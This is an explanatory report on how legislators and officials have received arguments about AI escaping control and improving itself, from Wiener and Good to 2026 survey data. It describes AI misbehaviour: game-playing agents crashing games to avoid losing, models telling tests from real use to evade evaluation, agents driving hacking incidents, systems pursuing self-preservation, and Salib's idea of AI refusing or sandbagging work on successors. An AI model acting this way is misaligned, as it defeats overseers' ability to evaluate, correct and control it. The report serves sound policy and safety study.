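# How policymakers have received arguments that AI could escape control or improve itself

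## The two arguments and the people asked to judge them

Some AI researchers argue that advanced AI systems could escape human control. Some also argue that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer follow it. Both ideas are decades old. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. But legislators, officials and heads of government now hear both arguments, often from the heads of the companies that build the systems. In May 2023 the heads of three large AI companies joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, in signing a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Salib (2024) recounts in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*.

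The two arguments are easy to confuse, but a person can accept either without the other. Salib, a law professor, points out that people might build a dangerous system without help from AI, so they could lose control of AI even if it never improved itself. An official might also believe that AI will soon accelerate its own development, and conclude that the country should reach that point first.

### Loss of control

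Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. AI systems become capable of difficult work and do it on their own, while people set the goal without watching each step.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that their developers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment.
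3. Such systems can evade oversight, for instance by behaving well only under test.
4. Once people notice, they cannot regain control, or can do so only at enormous cost.

Most of the theory concerns misalignment. Salib sets out the two ideas behind the standard account. The "orthogonality thesis" is that any level of capability can go with any goal, so a very capable system need not have benign aims. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that a few subgoals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, help with almost any final goal, so a system may pursue them even though nobody asked it to. He also gives a small, real example in which programmers penalised AI players for getting killed in video games, hoping they would learn to play well. Instead, the players found ways to crash the game when they were about to lose. By 2024 the AI company DeepMind had a list of 83 failures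 of this kind.

Those cases are harmless, and they support only the premise about unintended aims. Newer evidence on evasion comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering questions) also drove several hacking incidents in 2026. Such incidents make it harder to deny that systems act on their own in ways nobody wanted, but they do not establish that people would be unable to recover control. That is the easiest point for a sceptical official to dispute, because someone who accepts everything else may still think that an operator can always cut the power.

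The argument also differs from a warning about misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. A law against people using AI to write malicious software does not cover a system that breaks into a computer on its own, and an official who says that AI is dangerous may mean only misuse.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a loop in which an AI system builds a better successor, which then builds a better one still. The practical form in which people now discuss it is automated AI research: AI systems doing the work of developing AI. The argument runs:

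1. AI systems take over a growing share of AI research.
2. Better systems do that research faster, so each generation arrives sooner than the one before.
3. Human oversight does not speed up to match, and falls behind.

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely, which makes it hard to tell what a politician has agreed to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves it for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* applies it to any system that improves its own architecture, training or code and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The institute expects this to happen through many compounding steps rather than a single breakthrough. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the technical literature, says the system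 must also get better at producing the next improvement, so repeated optimisation alone does not count. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the "self" in the phrase refers to anything precise.

A little arithmetic shows why the loop alarms people. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build, and each later one takes a fraction *f* of the time before it. The total time for all generations is

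12 + 12*f* + 12*f*² + 12*f*³ + … = 12 / (1 − *f*) months, if *f* is below 1.

With *f* = 0.5, the generations take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on, for a total of 24 months. The first five take 23.25 months, and all later ones fit into the remaining three weeks or so. With *f* = 0.9, the total is ten years. With *f* = 1, a new generation arrives every year and the total grows without limit. Above 1, each generation takes longer than the last. Two people who agree on the mechanism and differ modestly about *f* can therefore disagree about whether a government has two years, ten, or no deadline at all. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where he names the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

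The sum can't serve as a forecast because it fits infinitely many generations into a finite time, which no physical process can do. In an older blog post, Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) rules out a literally infinite growth rate and adds that even exponential growth need not feel like an explosion. A savings account earning 1 per cent interest, for example, grows exponentially but slowly.

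The sum also leaves out time that cannot be shortened. A generation needs computing power, experiments that take a certain time to run, and people to review the results. If 3 of the original 12 months cannot be shortened and only the other 9 halve each time, the generations take 12 months, 7.5, 5.25 and so on, never fewer than 3, and ten of them take about 48 months instead of just under 24. Engineers call this effect Amdahl's law. The part of a process that has not sped up limits the pace of the whole. Each generation may also improve less than the last. If the first adds 40 points on some scale of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes 80 points, no matter how fast the generations come.

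These corrections remove the intelligence explosion, but they weaken the premise about oversight less, because most legislatures would still be far too slow to keep up with a new generation of AI every three months.

Salib attacks the loop from a different side. He grants that self-improvement may be technically easy and asks whether a system able to do it would choose to. His answer is that it often would not, because a stronger successor threatens the system that builds it in the same way that it threatens people. He imagines an AI set to make paper clips that builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the steel collector starts to dismantle the hardware on which its maker runs. Copying the original goal into the successor need not help. If the goal gives each system credit only for the clips that it produces itself, the two are rivals. (Salib treats words such as "fear" and "want"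 as metaphors; his case requires only that systems act as if they had such states.)

This gives AI systems a motive for restraint, but Salib needs two further claims to show that restraint is likely. The first concerns the order in which systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of a misaligned successor, and aligning that successor. A system that could improve itself before it could recognise the danger might go ahead unaware of it. Salib thinks safer orders are much more likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to recognise the danger, while alignment remains hard even for humans. The second claim is that AI systems could cooperate to hold back. Systems that would each prefer restraint might still race one another, as companies do, but he cites work in algorithmic game theory which suggests that AI systems can cooperate more easily than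 people. He predicts that progress would level off for a time near human ability, at least if the choice were left to the AI systems.

Much of the argument depends on that last condition. In today's automated AI research, companies decide to build the next model and AI systems do part of the work. A reluctant system would have to refuse the work or do it badly, and the paper gives legislators little reason to expect present models to do either. Salib concludes that estimates of the risk should fall somewhat and that regulators should put more effort into other dangers, including hacking and deception by systems that never improve themselves.

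### Where things stood in late 2026

Until recently officials had to judge the RSI argument on its reasoning, but in June 2026 Anthropic gave them figures. *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

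Writing code is easier to hand over to AI than research judgement. To test that judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. Where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic concluded that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. It thought the most likely path was for AI to do most of the development work while people choose the direction. It also warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control if rare faults in today's models became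 more frequent and harder to understand as the models built their successors.

In July, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's researchers and did not cross its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

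Days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, reads it as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models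 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

So the July finding is out of date, but the estimate that replaces it is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Salvaggio observes that Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He describes the study as commissioned by Anthropic, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work,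 though it accepts access and free use of models.

Some researchers doubt the loop. In June, Matthew Barnett, co-founder of an AI company, pointed to bottlenecks in data and computing power, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage said he was less convinced by RSI than many colleagues. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, collects their remarks and also calls the prospect distant. METR's study weakens the point about bottlenecks, since its investigators foresaw no significant ones in the coming year. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that after the study appeared, some critics argued that growing spending on computing power explained Anthropic's progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

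A stronger reason for doubt is that a doubling of pace is one speed-up, whereas the loop requires each speed-up to produce the next. People still direct the research at Anthropic, and Wen finds that existing studies do not yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. An official in late 2026 could reasonably believe that AI is speeding up AI research and remain undecided about the rest of the RSI argument.

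### Who the policymakers are

Policymakers include legislators, legislative aides, civil servants, national-security officials and members of a government, and they have very different powers. Legislators vote on laws and budgets and can question company executives at hearings, but a single legislator can decide almost nothing alone. Aides can't vote, but they choose which briefings reach the legislator and draft questions and amendments, so an argument that doesn't interest them may never reach the legislator.

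Civil servants turn laws into detailed rules and run the public bodies that test AI models, usually within powers that a legislature has already granted. National-security officials assess threats and advise on issues such as the export of advanced chips, and they do much of this work in secret. Ministers and heads of government set priorities, propose legislation and negotiate with other states. The pause that Anthropic described in June would be hard to arrange without them, because it would require several companies in several countries to stop under conditions that each could verify. Requiring companies to report accidents would take only a domestic law.

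Nearly all policymakers depend on others for their facts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in November that policymakers can hardly gauge the pace of progress from outside because most of the research happens within the companies, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). They also can't simply defer to experts on when to act. The Institute for Security and Technology finds broad agreement that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

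### Five degrees of uptake

People who claim that governments have "woken up" to these arguments, or have ignored them, usually don't say what would count as either. Uptake, meaning how far an argument has got with policymakers, has five degrees. A policymaker may hear the argument, believe it, say so in public, write it into an official text, or make it binding. The evidence for each is different: in order, a briefing on a calendar, an answer in a confidential survey, a speech, a national strategy, and a statute with penalties.

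Evidence that policymakers have heard an argument does not show that they accept it. Anthropic planned to engage lawmakers about recursive self-improvement in the months after its June publication, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Such meetings show that lawmakers heard the argument, but a lawmaker who nods along may only be polite. A speech may express conviction or a wish to look tough on technology companies. Even the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, warns in its opening pages that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

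Officials' silence and the rules they pass are also unreliable evidence of what they believe. Officials may believe an argument for years and keep quiet because it sounds like science fiction or because they have no remedy to offer. A legislature can pass a binding rule that would reduce the danger even if most members voted for it for another reason, such as concern about fraud or national rivalry. A rule can also bind without being law. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration, for example, is a number with consequences attached, but the company set it and can change it.

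## How officials dismissed the arguments, 1950 to 2023

Early versions of both arguments appeared in radio talks, journals and magazines before most of the officials who now hear them were born. The people who answered these arguments in print were mostly other scientists. Senior officials began to give their own answers in the 2010s, and when they dismissed them, they relied on conclusions that researchers had already reached.

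### Warnings and replies, 1951 to 2000

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, gave one of the first warnings. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he told his audience to expect machines to take control at some stage. That same year he also raised the idea of switching machines off. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his remark that people might keep machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, but that even then the species should feel greatly humbled.

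In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener explained why being able to unplug a machine might not be enough to control it. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His article, published in *Science*, began with the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People inferred from this that they could step in whenever they liked. Wiener's counterexample was a draughts (checkers) program that used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the value of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Such machines, he wrote, "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

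Wiener's main argument was that a machine could act too fast for people to stop it in time, even if it was neither hostile nor cleverer than a person. To stop a machine, people need a switch and a way to know when to use it. He compared people without that information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output could go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. If people cannot intervene in time, Wiener argued, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want. He applied this to nuclear war, where a machine that had learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival.

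Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known draughts program, replied in *Science* four months later. In an abridged passage in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie, it does not work by magic", and that it has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's rules. Wiener had partly invited this answer by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. But the passage does not address the argument about speed. It also allows for the danger that later theorists described, in which a machine pursues a subgoal that follows from the programmer's own instructions.

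Samuel held to his view. When a professor in Pittsburgh sent him an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he thought computers would always be severely limited. Samuel acknowledged in the same comments that they had since outgrown many of those limits, but he kept the reassuring conclusion even though this weakened the original basis for it.

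Newspapers presented the dispute as one authority against another. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that "electronic brains" pose no threat to man's place in the world. The essay treats Wiener as a precedent for today's false alarms because his predictions did not come true. That criticism is fair for his forecast of mass unemployment, but weaker for his warning about what would happen as machines became more capable, because for decades they remained far below the level he had in mind.

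The argument for recursive self-improvement came from I. J. Good. According to a timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), by 1959 Good was already describing an "explosion" in which machines design better machines, ending in either utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the version that people still quote. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines, and its successors would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

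Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though readers who know only the passage above may take the paper for a plea to slow down. He thought such a machine would probably be built before the end of the twentieth century. An official who now hears the RSI argument and decides that his country must build the machine first is closer to Good's view than many of the people who cite Good as predicting disaster.

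In *Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge gave a new date and a less optimistic forecast. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think people could confine it, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his guards would eventually find a way out. He also thought built-in rules would fail, since any rules strict enough to work would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

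Vinge also thought that governments were powerless to stop AI development. He argued that it would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets them first. His warning left officials with nothing to do, which made it easy to set aside whether or not they believed it.

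In April 2000, the magazine *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might each produce things that copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and he wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous lines of research. The essay was widely read, but no government applied his proposal to AI.

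### The expert verdicts

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, convened a panel of leading researchers to consider where AI might lead. Its co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported its interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. One working group suggested that the field should tell people how unlikely the radical outcomes were, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Other groups took up some of these challenges, including privacy, malicious software that learns, and liability for the errors of autonomous systems.

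The chairs attributed the calm to the field's slow progress. The panel had met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium and after a sudden advance, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from outsiders, and the report mentions a book and a forthcoming film called *The Singularity Is Near*.

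The forecast was sensible given the evidence available in 2009. The advice on public communication was harder to defend, because some panellists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to establish how likely its different versions were. If the field had not yet done that work, it had no good basis for telling the public that the likelihood was low.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that scepticism shaped the argument about recursive self-improvement. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, he and Bensinger recall that MIRI spent its early years among people who believed that AGI was impossible, that it could not exceed humans by much, or that it would naturally be good. They say recursive self-improvement was a conservative way to argue to these people that a sufficiently capable AI would not stop near human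 level. That conclusion did not depend on the first dangerous system rewriting its own code. They grant that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning, the method behind today's models, might go.

A reader's comment below the essay disputes this history. The commenter points out that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, intended to build a "seed AI", a small system that would improve itself, so self-improvement was its plan as well as a debating point. The AAAI report partly supports Soares, since the leading researchers did doubt an intelligence explosion, although the chairs never called human-level AI impossible. Soares may well be right about what the argument had to overcome. If so, that helps explain why the argument served officials poorly. Its proponents had concentrated on showing that machines could far surpass people, but a minister needs to know roughly when that might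 happen and what a government could do about it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) gave a second expert verdict in September 2016. It was the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The report surveyed uses of AI in eight areas, from transport to entertainment, and found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It added that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, or was likely to in the near future. That was accurate in 2016, but the finding covered only imminent threats, and a busy official could easily omit that limit from a briefing note.

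The two verdicts were also less independent than they looked. GeekWire describes AI100 as the idea of Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had co-chaired the AAAI panel. His role in both doesn't make either finding wrong, but an official who treated them as independent would have given his influence too much weight.

### What officials said, 2016 to 2021

A month later, the White House gave the fullest official answer. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee of the National Science and Technology Council described Good's loop and the fear that it could leave humans extinct or no longer in control of their destiny. The committee concluded that these long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy". It accepted what it called the consensus among private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the right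 near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. In either case, it said, the government should deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety, and fund long-term research. The committee also recommended that the government watch for milestones that might show general AI coming closer.

President Obama was more relaxed in an interview with *Wired* that October. He said he had told his national-security team not to worry too much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hostile people breaking into systems. He also joked that someone should stay close to the power cord. In doing so he repeated Turing's idea of an off switch, but did not address Wiener's point that nobody may know in time when to use it.

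In March 2017, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that AI taking American jobs was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar screen. Lists of officials who dismissed the danger of AI escaping control often include him because of this remark. It shows how remote capable AI seemed to a senior official, but it isn't evidence of what he thought about loss of control.

A few months later Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, and that governments should regulate it before it caused harm. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Musk answered that government should first gain insight into the technology. Ducey wanted to know what legislators should put in a law, an objection that applied even if Musk was right about the danger. At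 that time, few people who gave such warnings had draft legislation to offer.

Britain's House of Lords committee on AI published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. It found the popular picture of AI far removed from a more mundane reality, and reported researchers' worries that outlandish portrayals could cause a public backlash. Still, one of its five proposed principles was that nobody should give AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

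The British government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, was the exception to the pattern. It stated that the government took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". It also answered the expected objection that this sounded like science fiction, stating that the concern was not confined to the fringes of the field. This put the argument into an official text, the fourth degree of uptake, two years before most governments had a public position. It did not lead to the fifth degree. The passage was a small part of a plan about investment and growth, and it placed no duty on any developer.

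### Five reasons for dismissal

The reason officials gave most often was that the danger was far off, and as a forecast this was reasonable. In 2009, and still in 2016, AI systems did narrow tasks, and the people who built them expected general AI to take decades. The officials' mistake was to assume that a distant danger needed little preparation. Wiener had argued in 1960 that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with what the machines can do, and such understanding takes years to build. The White House committee partly accepted this when it asked for research and for milestones to be monitored. The forecast itself now looks weaker. Vinge's predicted window runs until 2030, and by late 2026 METR was attributing a measured acceleration in one company's research mostly to AI, as described above. In 2016 officials could simply cite the experts when they said "decades", but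 those who still say it have to explain this evidence away.

The charge that these arguments are science fiction is older, and it was always a weak argument. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), an article in *Fortune*, opened with the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in *U.S. News & World Report*, the editors asked Wiener whether the idea was just science fiction. He replied that there was a real danger of machines getting the upper hand, and that it came mainly from intellectual laziness. The AAAI panel and the Lords committee both made a version of the science-fiction charge.

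Officials had some grounds for dismissing the warnings as science fiction. Films do give a false picture of the technology, and the people who gave the warnings often drew on fiction. Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice, Vinge wrote novels, and Good recommended taking science fiction seriously. But the warnings were not false just because similar claims had first appeared in novels. The Singularity Institute said that robots rebelling out of resentment belong in fiction, and that the more plausible danger is systems that are indifferent to people and need the same scarce resources. Fiction could also lead officials to take a risk seriously, as when the film *WarGames* led President Reagan to ask about the security of military computers. The science fiction charge has lost force as real incidents have accumulated, though people in Washington still ridicule those who give such warnings as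 "doomers", a label that was common by 2025.

Deference to leading researchers was the most respectable of the five ways officials dismissed the arguments. An aide who called the best-known people in the field in 2009 or 2016 would mostly have heard that there was no reason to worry. A careful aide might have asked why they were confident. Much of their confidence rested on the field's slow progress, so it could be expected to change if progress sped up, and it did change. In March 2025 the AAAI published another presidential report, which gave artificial general intelligence its own chapter (AAAI, 2025). AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents a discussion of that chapter in which Horvitz appears with Stuart Russell, one of the best-known researchers to warn about loss of control.

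Some researchers remain sceptical of the danger. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76 per cent of the 475 researchers whom the AAAI surveyed for its 2025 report thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. Researchers could hold that view and still fear another route to general intelligence. The survey also predates the measurements of 2026. Officials can still quote eminent sceptics, but they can no longer claim that the field as a whole regards the danger as fanciful.

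Of the officials' objections, the complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms has held up best. The AAAI panel wanted to redirect attention to shorter-term problems, and AI100 recommended more research on fairness, security and privacy. Time a committee spends on extinction is time taken from problems such as biased hiring systems, which already have victims. The White House committee tried to resolve the conflict by arguing that the same policies would address both present harms and long-term dangers. That was nearly true in 2016, because the policies in question were research, expertise and monitoring. It stops being true when someone proposes to halt the training of a powerful model. That measure has serious drawbacks and does little about biased hiring, so an official has to decide how much weight to give the larger danger. Few officials had to make that choice before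 2023, which may be why the complaint seemed like a complete answer.

The field's record of hype gave sceptics their best evidence and gave officials reason to discount each new prediction. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* recalls that Marvin Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Herbert Simon, another pioneer, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on. Good's forecast for the twentieth century also failed, and Vinge conceded that enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years.

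A record of bad forecasts is a reason to distrust all forecasts, including reassuring ones. In the early 1950s Wiener himself denied that machines that could transcribe speech or translate between languages were in sight, and Samuel later listed this among Wiener's errors. The record is also little reason to doubt evidence that isn't a forecast, and an official in 2026 can look at what AI systems have done. Suspicion of hype is still healthy when applied to the source of that evidence, because so much of it comes from companies that use it to raise money.

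These reasons could all be sincere. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), the risk researcher Seth Baum asked what would happen if some people used them insincerely. He drew on the campaigns in which companies cast doubt on the harms of tobacco, industrial chemicals and fossil fuels to delay regulation. Baum thought that scepticism about superintelligence had so far been mostly honest intellectual debate. He expected that to change if large companies came to see regulation as a threat to their profits, and thought such a campaign would probably succeed because the subject is inherently uncertain and there are many honest sceptics. A company could pay to amplify existing doubts instead of inventing new ones.

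Baum's comparison is limited because tobacco companies denied a danger that outside scientists had documented, whereas in 2018 nobody had comparable evidence about superintelligence. Nor did he focus on the possibility that AI companies would endorse the warning themselves, as the heads of leading companies did in 2023. That led sceptics to suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful. A motive to deny or exaggerate a danger is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it cannot settle whether the claim is true.

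### The turn of spring 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, released eight days earlier, was then the most capable public model. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio signed it. The letter answered Ducey's 2017 question, at least in outline, by naming a measure, a threshold and a duration. No laboratory announced a pause. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of large language models, at once revived the complaint about distraction. They replied that the letter focused on imagined future risks and overlooked the harm that companies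 were already doing.

On 1 May 2023 *The New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had believed that AI more intelligent than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His reason mattered to officials as much as his fame. He had shared the White House committee's view of the timing, and he gave it up because of what the new models could do.

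The one-sentence statement on extinction risk followed on 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had kept it short so that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign. It asked that reducing the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority, but gave no mechanism, date or remedy. A signatory might have feared a runaway system or an engineered pandemic, so signing didn't show that someone accepted either the loss-of-control argument or the recursive self-improvement argument. But officials could no longer give the old answer that serious researchers did not believe in the danger, because Hinton and Bengio had signed, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

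British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already met the heads of those three companies on 24 May, and their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. At his government's initiative, 28 countries, including China and the United States, had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety by November.

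## Surveys of officials and of AI researchers

By the end of 2023 governments were warning publicly about advanced AI. Confidential surveys are a better guide to what officials believe than public statements, though the results depend heavily on who answers and how the questions are worded. The surveys give only limited support to the common claim that AI researchers worry about losing control of AI and policymakers do not, and some results contradict it.

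### The national-security survey

The fullest evidence on officials comes from *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which the Institute for Security and Technology released in September. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, supported the work. The team sent 350 invitations, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Most filled in an online form of more than 70 questions, and 16 answered in an interview.

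The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries, and about 87 per cent had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch event that her organisation had found this group very difficult to reach in the past.

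These respondents are not typical officials, however. They were a convenience sample, recruited through professional networks and other participants' suggestions. As a result, 93 per cent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 per cent worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their job. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably contains too many people who think AI is an important policy issue. Only about 16 of the roughly 97 respondents with government experience (17 per cent) had worked in or for Congress.

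This group expected AI to advance quickly. The median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032, and four in five expected them by 2035. The median forecast for the move to systems well beyond human level was 2038, although twenty respondents said it would never happen. Of the main findings, this short interval is the most relevant to the argument about recursive self-improvement, but it is weak evidence that respondents accepted that argument. They could expect rapid progress after AGI because of more computing power or investment, without believing that AI would repeatedly improve itself.

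The median respondent put the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent and clustered towards both ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median. The report's lead author said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, but the median respondent thought it twice as likely not to happen.

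Respondents considered catastrophe less likely. Twenty-six per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. A majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent.

When respondents ranked the threats that AI poses to national security, 72 per cent placed misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Disinformation came second, with 51 per cent. Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems, a slow form of losing control, tied for third with security flaws in AI systems, at 39 per cent each.

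Forty-two respondents also answered an optional section on cybersecurity, which included a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. None were highly confident that operators could, 28 per cent were somewhat confident, and 26 per cent were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The largest group, 48 per cent, said it depended entirely on implementation.

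A minority of respondents rejected the terms of the debate. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence are not "useful constructs to inform policy", and others accused companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment. People who take this view can still worry about AI, since a system with access to a military network could do great damage without matching people at everything. One respondent thought the benefits of current AI were vastly overestimated and its risks vastly underestimated.

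### The 61 per cent headline

The Institute for Security and Technology ran a survey to learn how officials weigh the risk of AI against its benefits. It modelled the survey on Arthur Compton's wartime judgement of whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The result it stressed most was that 61 per cent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

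To get this figure, the team compared two answers. Respondents chose a range for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. They also chose a range for the highest probability that society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both, and they divided as follows:

- 45 per cent, or 25 people, put the risk in a higher range than their limit.
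- 16 per cent, or 9 people, put it in the same range.
- 39 per cent, or 22 people, put it in a lower range.

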